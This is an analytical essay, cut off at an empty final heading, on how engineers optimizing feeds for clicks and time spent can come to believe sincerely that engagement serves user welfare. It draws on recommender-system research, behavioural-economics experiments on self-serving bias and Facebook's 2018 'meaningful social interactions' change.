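# Motivated reasoning among builders of systems that optimize for user wellbeing

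## When do clicks, time spent and ratings track what is good for users?

Social media services, video sites, search engines and advertising networks use software to choose much of what people see. The software ranks posts, videos or links by a score, and engineers keep adjusting it to increase some measured quantity, such as clicks, comments, minutes watched or daily visits. These companies generally earn more when people use their products more, and many of them have also held that users are better off when these numbers rise. That belief may be right, and a person can hold it honestly. But it also serves the companies' financial interests, so it is a natural place to look for motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence to favour a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Developers of AI assistants now have a similar belief to examine, because they train and evaluate their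 models partly on people's ratings of answers.

To tell a biased belief from a reasonable one, we need to know what the evidence supported, so it matters how closely clicks, time spent and ratings track user welfare. User welfare means how well things go for a user, including by the user's own considered judgment. These metrics track it over some range and under some conditions, but a team that watches only the metrics can't easily see where that range ends.

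### How a team tunes a feed

A recommender is the software that selects posts for a feed, the scrolling list people see when they open an app. It has to leave most posts out, because users of Twitter (now X) write around 400 million a day and each user reads a few hundred at most. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the usual steps, in which the software removes clearly illegal material, gathers candidate posts and ranks them. To rank them, the team needs a proxy metric, a number that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, such as keeping people entertained.

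The usual proxies measure engagement, which is recorded use of a product, such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop at which people from seven large platforms compared methods. The core of a ranking score, they report, is typically a weighted sum of predictions:

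score = w₁ × (chance that this user clicks) + w₂ × (chance that this user comments) + …

Hundreds of further terms and adjustments often sit on top.

Engineers do much of the tuning by adjusting weights. To try doubling the weight on comments, for example, an engineer runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the changed feed and compares them with the rest. These tests typically run for one or two weeks. The change ships if the target metric goes up and no guardrail metric worsens beyond a set limit. Crashes or reports of harassment would be natural guardrail metrics. Some teams also keep a holdout, a group of users who go without a change for months, to measure its long-run effect. A few firms have used holdouts and found that a short-run gain later became a loss.

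After a few hundred rounds of this, the feed is very good at producing the target metric, but it may not be good for users. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a feed, this happens through selection. As long as nobody ranks by comments, posts with many comments may well be the ones people enjoy. Once a team does, the feed fills with whatever draws comments, including quarrels, and the old correlation may not hold because it came from a different mix of posts. The law describes a tendency, though, and optimizing hard for a metric does no damage if every easy way of raising it also serves the goal.

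### The case for engagement

People tend to come back to what they value. Economists infer preferences from choices, an approach they call "revealed preference", and it works fairly well for most goods. A café that fills up every morning is probably offering something its customers value. Engagement data also cover every user, cost almost nothing to collect and don't depend on users being willing to fill in a form.

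Experiments inside the firms give the argument some support. Cunningham and colleagues collect several in which a platform replaced some users' ranked feed with a roughly chronological one. In 2020, this reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in a long-running chronological group at Twitter saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds used quality filters as well as engagement predictions, so these differences can't all be attributed to engagement ranking. Still, people used the ranked product more, for months or years, and the simplest explanation is that many of them liked it better.

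Teams also have a fair practical reason to use a proxy such as clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom shift satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A team can get an answer from clicks in a week, whereas testing on wellbeing mostly produces noise. But because these effects are so hard to detect, a team would usually report "we found no effect on wellbeing" whether the change was harmless or mildly bad.

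### Chips and salad

The café argument assumes that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host doesn't know whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without hesitation.

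Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The considered self gets an average value *v* from each item in the feed until it loses interest; after each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. Time spent elsewhere would be worth *W* per item. The impulsive self reaches for the next item with probability *p*, called "moreishness", whatever the considered self thinks. The user can leave only when the impulsive self doesn't reach for another item. Before opening the app, the considered self forecasts the whole session, including the part it will not control, and stays away if the total is negative. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

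Two formulas follow, for a user who does open the app:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun, which adds to length but subtracts from welfare. Setting *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9 shows what happens as content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

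| Moreishness (*p*) | Session length (items) | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If *p* stays at zero and the team instead finds content that stays interesting for longer, so that *q* rises to about 0.93, sessions again last 14 items, and welfare is 14. A team that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 cannot tell from session length whether it has helped its users or reduced their benefit by two fifths. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of the app, just before she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximum engagement also leaves the user with zero welfare in a case where moreish content is somewhat more valuable per item, even though some moreishness is then good for her.

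In this model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The most engaging content can differ from the best content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds interest longer while being worth less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. If moreishness *p* never exceeds α and the value per item *v* always lies within β of some value *v*₀, the user loses at most 2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α), where *T* is the session length under the best content. With α and β both at 0.05, *v*₀ at 2 and *T* at 10, the loss is at most about 1.1 from a possible welfare of about 10.

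In this model, whether engagement tracks what is good for users depends on the kind of content a platform carries, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out which kind it has. A platform can ask people after a session how satisfied they are and plot the answers against session length. Among long enough sessions, satisfaction rises with length if *q* is greater than *p* and falls if *p* is greater. The platform can also check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people open the app.

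The model's results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. It treats the considered self as the real user by stipulation. It also assumes that this self knows its own weakness, which is why the user's net benefit never falls below zero. Someone who underestimates the pull of the next item could open the app every day and be worse off for it. Real platforms also observe far more than session length. Even so, a team with good intentions and plenty of data can make its users worse off by assuming that behaviour reveals preference, without any greed or self-deception.

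### How a true belief goes stale

The model compares kinds of content, but the same error can also develop over time. Suppose that each of a user's first 20 minutes a day adds 1 to her welfare and each later minute subtracts 0.5. Early on, the service increases her daily use from 10 minutes to 12, which raises her welfare from 10 to 12. Both rise by 20%. A careful team that surveyed its users that year would find time and welfare rising together, and could reasonably make time its target.

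Some years later she spends 30 minutes a day, and a new feature raises that to 36. The team's dashboard shows a 20% rise in time spent, as it did for the first launch, but her welfare falls by 20%, from 20 − 5 = 15 to 20 − 8 = 12.

The mistake is also hard to catch with the obvious checks. At 36 minutes she is still better off than she was at 10, so a comparison with the early days shows progress. Her total stays positive until the sixtieth minute, so she would still choose the app over no app. Only the last minutes do harm, and to find it someone has to ask about those minutes in particular. The team once had good evidence for its belief, and the belief could become false without anyone lying or ignoring evidence. By then the team may also have come to treat minutes as the goal, which researchers call surrogation.

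### Posts that hold attention and posts that people ask for

Outsiders can partly measure how far real feeds depart from what users want by asking the users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants reviewed both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one, answering yes, indifferent or no.

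Judged by users' answers across all tweets, Twitter's ranking did slightly better than chronological order, by 0.06 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people, and 0.2 counts as a small effect). On political tweets it did worse, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. A team that checked those gains against users' average answers across all tweets would have been mildly reassured and would have missed the worse result for political tweets.

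The audit sampled each timeline at isolated moments. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and they rated about twenty tweets one by one, which is not much like scrolling. Later work had similar results, though. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' self-described values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but weakly and negatively with the values that the ranking amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

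Epstein and colleagues found that posts people liked or reposted fitted their values, but posts they replied to fitted much less well, presumably because people reply to argue. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The study had only 961 labelled acts of engagement, from 149 people, and the researchers say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. If it holds up, part of the gap between engagement and welfare comes from a choice of weights, which a team could change quickly.

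Better feeds don't always reduce engagement, either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more time on X when researchers reordered their feeds with prosocial aims.

### Minutes that people would rather not spend

Ratings of single posts provide little evidence about whether the thirtieth minute of use is good for someone. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much people would reduce their use if they could stick to a plan. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Some participants, chosen at random, were offered $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. A separate random draw determined who received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Limits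 took effect the next day, and most users could not override them immediately.

The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After it stopped, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for three weeks and 12 minutes less a day for the next three, which is consistent with habit. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them to the end, and on average they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want to spend every minute they spend on the apps. People also used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, so the far-sighted user in Kleinberg's model is somewhat idealized.

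From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure is less certain than the others because it depends on a model with assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade, and it leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's. The volunteers were not representative, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably raised the numbers. Gentzkow discloses litigation consulting for clients including Facebook, which would, if anything, create a bias against this result.

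Using the apps a third too much does not mean that they do harm overall, according to *Digital addiction*, a policy brief in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment. The brief puts the cost of overuse at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, and cites estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American consumers. On these figures, users lose from the extra time but gain overall. Overuse also varies widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also distinguishes features that make people want to allow themselves more use in future from features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds raise time spent, so a metric of time spent does not separate them.

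### Use that makes sense only because others use

Researchers get those large estimates of consumer value by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give up an app while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this is the wrong comparison if being the only one without the app is itself unpleasant.

A student's wellbeing is *u*(1, *X*) when she and a share *X* of others use the app, and *u*(0, *X*) when the others use it but she does not. The standard measure is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). The value of the app's existence to her is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), which compares her life now with a world where nobody has it. If *u*(0, *X*) is low enough, the standard measure can be positive while the value of the app's existence is negative. She is then in a trap, where she uses the app willingly but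 wishes it did not exist.

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students to put prices on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, with a chance that the researchers would carry out their choices. To quit alone, the average TikTok user wanted $55 and the average Instagram user $47. If other participating students on their campus were asked to quit too, the figures fell to $39 and $37. For a shutdown covering all participating students, themselves included, users would pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence. Taken at face value, the gap between being paid $55 and paying $24 puts the cost of being left out of TikTok at $79 for four weeks. Navigation apps, included as a check, kept a large positive value throughout, so the result does not simply reflect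 the question format or a general dislike of phones.

Product teams can't detect a trap of this kind with an ordinary A/B test or a holdout, however long it runs. Both change the feed for some users while nearly everyone around them stays on the platform, so they measure the effect of the change only when other people are still using the platform.

The size of the effects is less certain than the logic behind them. The main samples were 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, all students, and only 57% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably like the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Participants also thought the campus-wide shutdown had only about a 45% chance of happening.

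### Are people's answers a better guide than their behaviour?

All of this evidence favours what people say, or choose in advance, over what they do in the moment. That preference needs a defence, because people's answers can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each participant's timeline from the tweets that the person had most wanted to see. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, while hostility towards the reader's opponents barely changed. It is not obvious that such a feed is better for its reader. The pool held only about twenty tweets, and a larger one might have included civil posts from opponents.

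People's stated preferences also depend on how a question is worded and whether money is at stake. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 33% of TikTok users said in a plain survey question that they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60% showed that preference in choices with money at stake. For Instagram, the survey figure was the higher one, at 57% compared with 46%.

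Most users never answer surveys, so platforms that try to rank posts by survey answers use software to predict what those users would have said. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions explained about 4% of the variation in answers. A predicted rating is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to clicks.

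The most persuasive evidence here comes from choices that people made ahead of temptation and with something at stake, such as a limit that binds tomorrow or a price for the next four weeks. These choices are considered behaviour, so they can't be dismissed as impulse or mere talk. Even so, they don't settle what is good for a person. Participants who received the limit tool from Allcott and colleagues used their phones less, as most of them had wanted, and reported fewer signs of addictive use, but their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

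## How can sincere people come to believe that what pays also helps?

A team can overrate its product without any bias, as when a belief about time spent was once true but no longer is. A financial interest can make such mistakes more likely and harder to correct, even among people who would never lie about them. Psychologists and economists have studied how this happens, mostly in experiments on students. Almost none of that work took place inside technology firms, so we can use it to identify which mechanisms to look for in a company but not to estimate how strong they are there.

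### Wanting a conclusion and needing reasons for it

In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed decades of experiments and argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and gives it up if she can't. But her wish affects which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind. Each step feels like ordinary reasoning, so she doesn't notice that a different wish would have led her to different evidence.

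In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. In a related experiment, people read a medical study, and those whose habits it threatened rated its methods as less sound than other readers did. They could still tell the study's stronger parts from its weaker ones, so they were biased even though they read carefully. This is a reason to doubt that analytical skill alone protects engineers from motivated reasoning.

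What people want to believe can also affect when they stop reasoning. Kunda discusses a theory by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski that people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever they want to believe, but stop at different points. Kunda herself thinks that what they want can also change which evidence they consider.

### The same steps in product work

A product team goes through each of these steps whenever it decides whether a change is good for users. It first has to choose a metric, and words such as "value" and "wellbeing" can be defined in many ways. In research Kunda describes, most people rate themselves above average, but they do so more for vague traits, such as sensitivity, than for precise ones, and less when the experimenter supplies a definition. A team that defines "value" for itself can similarly settle on a definition by which its feed does well, and believe in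 it.

The choice of survey question also leaves room for motivated reasoning. "Did you enjoy this session?" and "Would you rather have spent less time here?" are both fair questions, but a feed could do well on one and badly on the other. A team that writes several questions and keeps the one with the most encouraging answers may feel it has found the question users understood best.

A team can scrutinize bad results more than good ones even if every check it runs is good practice. Suppose a change harms users and a single test has an even chance of detecting the harm. If the team ships the change whenever a test comes back clean, but repeats any test that finds harm and drops the change only after three such findings in a row, it will ship the harmful change seven times in eight. With only one test, it would have shipped it half the time. Everyone involved can still truthfully say that they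 replicated a surprising result before acting on it.

Early stopping works in much the same way. A team may end an experiment after two weeks if the numbers look good but let it run longer if they look bad. When it stops early, it never learns whether the gain would have faded or reversed over several months, which holdouts are designed to measure.

A launch review may not correct this. Kunda reports experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Reviewers who arrive after the analysis may get a polished defence of a conclusion the team reached less carefully.

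### Experiments that give people an interest

Someone who profits from a belief may have held it before there was any money in it, so researchers assign interests at random to test whether the interest causes the belief. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of such experiments. The experimenters paired people as plaintiff and defendant in a case where a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, with a reward for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees rising the longer they took.

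In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants', even though both sides had the same information and a reason to be accurate. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much less likely to settle, and failing to settle cost both sides money.

One version of the experiment varied only when people learned their role. Some participants knew their side before they read the case file, and others learned it only after they had read the file and recorded their guesses (Autor 2006, lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Knowing their side while reading widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500, according to a survey of such experiments in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele 2021). The bias therefore seems to enter mainly as people take in the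 evidence. An analyst who knows which result would support the launch before she opens the data is in the same position as the participants who knew their side before reading. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, the effect was about half as large but still substantial.

Warning participants about the bias did not help, because they expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. In a study of 49 pairs of business students, 35% of the pairs who were not given this exercise failed to settle, compared with 4% of those who were. The exercise also reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses from about $22,000 to under $5,000.

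These were students with small stakes and a file they had never seen. Schwardmann and colleagues tested more experienced people, 473 debaters from 58 countries, at four international competitions where the organizers assign each team a side at random. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then, just before speaking, answered questions with a cash prize for accuracy.

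On average, debaters rated factual claims that suited their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side of the motion would win in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly shrink either gap. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts but just as confident in their side.

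The effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and average about a fifth of the size of those in the laboratory studies. Before the debate, the researchers found no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes preparing their side's case, and none had a career or shares that depended on it.

Schwardmann and colleagues also list an experiment closer to the belief that what pays also helps. Chen and Gesche (2017) paid some financial advisers in a laboratory game a commission for recommending a particular asset. When later investing their own money, these advisers were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose that asset than advisers who had earned no commission. They had apparently come to think well of the asset they had been paid to recommend. The experiment had only 99 participants, so the exact figure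 is uncertain.

### Convenient standards and convenient ignorance

People can also judge the facts correctly and still pick a standard that suits them. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which people stuffed envelopes in pairs. Both members did the same amount of work, but the experimenter credited one with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The member credited with more then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

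Konow next asked the same people to divide money between two strangers with the same unequal credits. They now had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Some participants seem to have adopted the rule that justified their own share and then applied it in good faith to others. If product teams are similar, a metric that someone chose for convenience could later feel like a principle.

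People can also practice strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because having it would create a duty or a liability. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger with $5. When the payoffs were visible, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, participants still knew that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but they didn't know which was better for the stranger. Half the time, the $6 option was better for both. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among people who clicked and learned that the $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25% took it. Apparently, many participants were content not to know facts that would have led them to be generous.

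A company may have reasons for not running a study other than the wish to avoid looking selfish. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) repeated the experiment with new participants and added a version in which the person choosing had no money at stake and was deciding between payoffs for two other people. Many still didn't click. Across studies with 4,626 participants in total, the wish to avoid looking selfish, even to oneself, explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The rest had other causes, which may include laziness, inattention and confusion.

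### When pay makes the metric the goal

Unlike these experiments, *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), the accounting paper that gave surrogation its name, examined what happens when people work with a metric every day. Participants played managers whose firm used measures to track how well it was carrying out its strategy. Managers whose pay depended on a single measure were more likely to make decisions as if the measure were the strategy itself. Paying them on several measures of the same strategy weakened the effect, presumably because three imperfect numbers are harder to mistake for one goal.

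Surrogation differs from motivated reasoning because it requires no unwelcome evidence and no conclusion to defend. A manager who has spent two years raising comments per user may have stopped asking what the comments were for. But paying the manager to hit the number can cause both surrogation and motivated reasoning, because it keeps the manager's attention on the metric and gives them a reason to resist anyone who points out that raising it no longer serves the goal.

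### How the belief spreads through a company

Colleagues can correct a biased analyst, but Spiekermann remarks that biased beliefs are easier to keep when all of one's peers share them. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) explains in *Groupthink* why a whole group may end up sharing them. In his model, people care now about how their future looks, so bad news is painful before it does any damage. Each person can choose to put the news out of mind, which makes the outlook seem brighter but leads to bad decisions later.

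A simple example with invented numbers shows how this spreads among colleagues. Suppose a project is worth 10 to each employee if it is sound. If it is flawed and everyone carries on with it, each employee loses 10, and nine tenths of that loss comes from what colleagues do. The employees have received bad news about the project, and a share *d* of an employee's colleagues are ignoring it.

outlook if she faces the news = −9*d*

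outlook if she ignores it = 10

gain in outlook from ignoring it = 10 + 9*d*

Suppose a worker who acts on a false belief will later suffer a loss of 15. If all her colleagues are realistic, ignoring bad news gains her only 10, so she accepts it. Once more than five ninths of them are in denial, the gain exceeds 15 and she joins them. The same group could therefore end up realistic or in denial, depending on how many were in denial at the start.

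In Bénabou's model, denial spreads among colleagues only when one person's denial makes the truth worse for the others. If their persistence did some good even in a flawed project, the bad news would be easier to face and denial would tend to limit itself. Denial also tends to spread from leaders to employees, because leaders' mistakes affect employees' prospects more than employees' mistakes affect leaders'. A junior researcher who doubts the main metric can't do much about the strategy but will share in its consequences. The model shows that this can happen among fairly rational people, but not how often it does.

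The prevailing belief in a company can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of the junior staff think engagement is good for users and half doubt it. Believers propose more changes that raise engagement, so the company promotes believers at twice the rate of doubters. After three rounds of promotion, believers outnumber doubters eight to one among the senior staff. They may all be sincere and have reasoned well from what they saw, but the believers will rarely hear the opposing view from a peer. Hiring by the same criterion would have a similar effect, as would doubters leaving.

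Companies can employ people to check such beliefs, but those people have interests too. Clients choose and pay their auditors, for example, and can replace them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that auditors give way on small points over the years, each time for a reason that seems adequate, and come to see the accounts as the client does. It argues that corruption is usually the wrong explanation for bad audits. In experiments described in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), people's private judgments favoured the party they were working with, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Forensic psychologists may show a similar bias. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article, cites a finding that experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave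 defendants higher risk scores on the same facts.

An in-house team that studies user welfare is in some ways less independent than an auditor, because it has only one client and usually needs that client's permission to publish. A reassuring result from such a team therefore deserves somewhat less trust, while a worrying one is more credible than usual because the team reported it despite pressure to please the client.

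### Could unequal scrutiny be reasonable?

People who check bad news harder than good news may have good reasons to doubt it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make this point in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In many of the best-known experiments, the people who wanted different conclusions also started with different beliefs, and someone who finds a result implausible is right to suspect the study. These experiments therefore can't show that people's wishes, rather than their prior beliefs, caused the extra scrutiny. Kunda had already acknowledged this problem, noting that smokers who doubted a report on the dangers of smoking may have thought smoking fairly safe all along.

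People can reasonably disagree sharply about the quality of the same study if they started with different beliefs about what it tested. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% are no better than a coin toss. A team thinks there is a 10% chance that its feed harms users, and a critic thinks there is a 90% chance. If a study then reports harm, Bayes' rule implies that the team should give the study only a 44% chance of being sound, while the critic should give it 88%.

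By the same rule, though, the team must raise its estimate of harm from 10% to 50%. If a second, independent study also reports harm, the estimate should reach 90%. Prior belief can justify examining unwelcome studies closely, but it can't justify staying just as confident after several of them unless the team found serious flaws.

The experiments with random assignment answer the objection more directly. Neither the debaters nor the plaintiffs and defendants chose their sides, so their earlier opinions can't explain why their beliefs moved towards the sides they were assigned. Kunda's caffeine study used men as a comparison group, since they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article. These studies show that an interest can bias beliefs, but not that it did so in a particular company, where nobody assigned the interests at random and the staff may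 have joined because they already believed in the product.

One way to distinguish motivated reasoning from the influence of prior belief inside a company is to compare how it treats good and bad news that are equally surprising. A team that expects a small benefit should be about as suspicious of a study that finds an enormous benefit as of one that finds modest harm. If the team picks apart the study that finds harm but puts the favorable one in a presentation, prior belief doesn't explain the difference well.

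### Four explanations and the documents they would leave behind

A company may hold or profess a false belief about user welfare for four main reasons. In honest error, people weighed the evidence fairly and got it wrong. In motivated reasoning, they believed what they said but had judged the evidence by uneven standards. In strategic ignorance, they suspected a problem and avoided learning more. In knowing concealment, they accepted internally that the product did harm and told outsiders otherwise. Each should leave different traces in internal documents.

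| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Similar checks on good and bad results; reasons for a metric that predate the results; a change of course soon after clear evidence arrives | Staff reject warnings for flaws that they overlook in welcome studies |
| Motivated reasoning | Long critiques of bad news and quick acceptance of good news; metrics or questions that change after a bad result; private messages that agree with public claims | Private messages contradict the public claims, or scrutiny is even |
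| Strategic ignorance | Cheap and useful studies that managers decline, narrow or stop, with worries about what the company would then have to do or disclose | Managers commission the risky studies and read them |
| Knowing concealment | Executives accept a finding of harm and then approve statements that deny it; drafts that lose the finding on the way to publication | The people who spoke had not seen the finding, or had rejected it for reasons they believed |

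Some of these traces are ambiguous. A company might decline a study out of strategic ignorance, but it might also have a tight budget or little interest, and the results from Exley and Kessler suggest that such ordinary explanations are common. The case for strategic ignorance is much stronger if someone wrote down why the answer would be unwelcome. Limits on who may read a report are also ambiguous, because a company may want to keep the public from either misunderstanding the findings or learning about them at all.

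When people say the same things in private as in public, that is good evidence that they are not lying, but it does not show whether their reasoning was motivated or they made an honest mistake. Telling these apart requires seeing how the same people handled welcome and unwelcome results over time, which a few leaked memos rarely show. Staff may also write less down once they expect a court or a journalist to read their messages, so a clean record is weaker evidence of good faith in later years than in earlier ones.

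Different explanations can also apply to different people at the same company. A researcher may be convinced that a feature does harm while her manager doubts the study, an executive avoids the briefing, and a spokesperson repeats in good faith what the executive told him. The company's public statement is false regardless, but whether anyone lied depends on who had read the study and what that person then said or approved.

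## How did Facebook come to count interactions as wellbeing?

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that get people interacting with each other, and told users this would be better for them. Staff measured the change using meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of likes, comments, shares and messages. Internal documents leaked in 2021 trace that belief from the research behind it to the formula, and through nearly three years of evidence that the formula also rewarded anger.

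### What the research supported

A month before the announcement, Ginsberg and Burke (2017) argued in *Hard Questions*, a blog post published by Facebook, that whether social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. Ginsberg led research for the Facebook app, and Burke was a social psychologist at the company. By their account, people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts tend to feel worse afterwards, while people who message friends and comment on their posts tend to benefit.

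The post cited academic studies and reported some unflattering results. In a University of Michigan experiment, researchers told some students to spend 10 minutes just reading Facebook and told others to post or talk to friends there. When the day ended, the students who had only read reported lower moods than the others. Burke's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University linked more frequent exchanges, such as messages and comments, to less loneliness, less depression and better social support. The link was stronger for exchanges with close friends, and broadcasting status updates alone wasn't enough.

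Two other studies fit the distinction less well. Researchers at UC San Diego and Yale found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though liking a post is a form of interaction. At Cornell, stressed students felt better about themselves after scrolling through their own profiles, which is passive. So the evidence best supported a fairly narrow claim, that one-to-one exchanges with close friends are associated with feeling better. As the post describes them, none of the studies looked at arguments between strangers in the comments on news stories.

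### Two reasons for one change

Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's main feed, News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher, and it would favour posts from friends and family over public ones. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But his examples of posts that would do well included news articles and videos that prompt a lot of discussion, and that kind of discussion is already quite different from a chat between close friends.

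Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on the service. Inside the company, staff discussed another reason for it, the fear that users might eventually leave altogether. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal memos that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn people into zombies with too much video, but added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

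If that employee was right, the two reasons hardly conflict. Zuckerberg also made the commercial case openly. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reported that he wrote in early 2018 that time spent interacting is more profitable than time spent passively watching or reading, because people will sit through ads for something they care about. He may have been right about the psychology and the money. But the company now had a financial interest in a psychological claim, and it already wanted more comments.

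### Where the documents come from

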